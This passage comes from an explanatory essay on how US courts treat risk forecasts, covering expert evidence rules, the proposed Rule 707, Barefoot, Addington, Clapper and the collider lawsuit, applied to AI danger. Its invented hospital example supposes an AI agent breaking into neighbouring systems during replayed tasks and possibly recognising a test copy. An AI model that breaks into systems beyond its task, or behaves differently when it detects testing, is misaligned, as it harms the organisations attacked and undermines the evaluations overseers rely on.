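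In the bare version, the expert says only that the figure reflects long experience and that leading researchers are worried too. In the other version, the expert explains how the figure was calculated. Testers replayed 10 million tasks like the hospital's on a copy of the network, and the agent broke into a neighbouring system 20 times, or twice per million tasks. The hospital expects to run 100,000 tasks a year. If break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

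1 − e^(−100,000 × 0.000002) = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

The expert also made 40 earlier forecasts of break-in rates by the same method, and 38 of them came within a factor of four of the observed rate. The expert therefore divides and multiplies the estimated rate by four, which gives a range of about 5% to 55%, and reports this range alongside the 18%.

| What the judge would consider | Bare version | Version with a method |
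|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nobody can repeat the expert's reasoning | Others can rerun the tasks |
| Error rate | Unknown | 2 of 40 forecasts missed by more than a factor of four |
| Data | Other people's worries | 10 million replayed tasks |
| Gap between data and conclusion | The expert's word has to fill it | The expert must show that the replays resemble the hospital's real work |

A judge would probably exclude the bare estimate and admit the one with a range, although both give the same number. The range is very wide, but the court can use it to decide how much to rely on the estimate. A court could use the errors that researchers measured in Anthropic's forecasts of rare harmful outputs in the same way.

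The hospital could still challenge the better version. Forty forecasts is a small record, and at 95% confidence the true share within a factor of four could be as low as about 83%. The agent might also have recognised the copied network as a test. If the earlier forecasts all concerned single chatbot replies, they would be weak evidence about an agent that takes hundreds of actions, and the judge might find a gap like the one in *Joiner*. The gap would be far wider if the expert also claimed that a break-in at the clinic would lead to a national catastrophe, because the replays don't measure that step.

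### Forecasts that come from a machine

The clinic might submit an AI system's printed estimate of 18% without an expert. Rule 702 applies to the opinion of an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply to AI output submitted without an expert. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would require such output to meet the same conditions as an expert's opinion.

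After mixed public comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. Under the draft's notes, judges should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but the party offering it may be able to overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and its low error rate.

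These conditions suit the evidence in AI safety cases, because developers now often use one model to grade another. A log records an agent's actions, but a grading model's classification of 20 of those actions as break-ins is closer to an expert's opinion, and a court would want to know how often the grader is wrong.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to publish its redraft for comment, and no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Specialists who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing"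 the judiciary's AI rules project.

### Predictions of violence that were mostly wrong

Courts have not always required forecasts to have a low error rate, even in death penalty cases. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court considered the death sentence of Thomas Barefoot, who had murdered a police officer in Texas. The jury could impose that sentence only if it found "a probability" that he would commit further violent crimes and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

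The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three. The majority still allowed the predictions as evidence, because nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong and it trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors would give a doctor's opinion more weight than it deserved.

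A method that is usually wrong can still be informative. Suppose that 10% of convicted murderers would be violent again, and that a third of those whom psychiatrists call dangerous would be. The label then more than triples the probability of violence, from 10% to 33%, but most people given the label would still not be violent. Whether 33% is enough depends on what "a probability" means, which the Texas law did not define. The jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that there was a probability of violence, but that probability could have been fairly small. Grigson's certainty made this hard for jurors to see, because he claimed to be 100% sure of a kind of prediction that, in this example, would be wrong 67% of the time.

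*Barefoot* is a weak precedent for someone who wants to present an AI forecast in a federal civil trial. The Supreme Court decided it ten years before *Daubert*, and the question was whether the Constitution barred the testimony from a state sentencing hearing, not whether it met Rule 702. JD Supra reports that the notes to the rule's 2023 amendment now advise forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their methods are subjective. Still, it is odd that the Supreme Court allowed forecasts with a known and very poor record, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded one in Musk's case that had no record at all.

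Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could find out whether he would have been violent again. Similarly, nobody could check the forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was shelved.

### How sure a court must be before it acts

Once a court admits a forecast as evidence, the standard of proof determines how convincing it must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court considered how strong a state's evidence must be before it confines someone indefinitely in a mental hospital. Texas's highest court had accepted a standard of "more likely than not". The Supreme Court required at least "clear and convincing" evidence, because the person stood to lose much more from a mistake than the state did. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatry is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard in showing that someone was likely to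 be dangerous.

The Court's reasoning about mistakes can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the person is dangerous, W the cost of confining someone harmless and R the cost of releasing someone dangerous. Confinement has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)W < pR, so p > W/(W + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches "more likely than not". If wrongful confinement is three times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold rises to 75%. Lawyers sometimes put "clear and convincing" at about 75%, though the Court gave no number.

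With an AI model, by contrast, a mistaken release may be the worse error. Withholding a safe model costs its developer money and deprives customers of a useful tool, but nobody loses their liberty. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, then under the formula, withholding is the better choice once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. This supports a lower standard of proof for restricting a model than for confining a person. But the argument holds only if the probability is estimated from evidence, because multiplying a guess by an enormous harm can justify almost any restriction.

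### Suing before the harm happens

Someone who asks a federal court to prevent a future harm needs a forecast even to establish standing, which requires a personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing.

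The majority required an injury that was "certainly impending" and rejected a lower court's test of an objectively reasonable likelihood. It broke the plaintiffs' forecast into five steps. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law and not another, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. If each step had an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the probability of all five would be

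0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

The Court did not do this calculation, and it probably would not have accepted 33% if it had. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so the standard is less absolute than "certainly impending" suggests. The secrecy of the surveillance also made the plaintiffs' case harder to prove. Four months after the ruling, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed much more about how the government used the law.

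In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that it might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. She found that American involvement in the project was too small to trigger the environmental law they relied on.

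The appeal court agreed in 2010 that the case could not continue, but for a different reason. It held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury that gives standing. There was also a second obstacle, because the European organisation CERN ran the collider and an order against the American government would not have stopped it. Even an excellent forecast would not have removed that obstacle. Someone who sued one AI developer over a danger that its competitors also create could face a similar problem.

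The collider's defenders also had stronger evidence than AI developers have. For billions of years, cosmic rays had caused collisions at least as energetic on Earth and other bodies without destroying them, and the collider has since run for years without the predicted disaster. AI agents have no comparable natural record, and they have already carried out break-ins. A company that an agent has attacked can sue for the damage without relying on a forecast, but to get an order against future attacks it must show that it faces a threat of another attack.

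The invented clinic would also need a strong forecast to get a preliminary injunction, which would keep the agent off the network until trial. It could argue that an 18% chance of a break-in within a year is a substantial risk and gives it standing, and the measured rate behind that figure makes the fear more than speculative. But the test for an injunction is stricter. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A judge who took "likely" to mean more than 50% could accept every step of the expert's calculation and still refuse the injunction.
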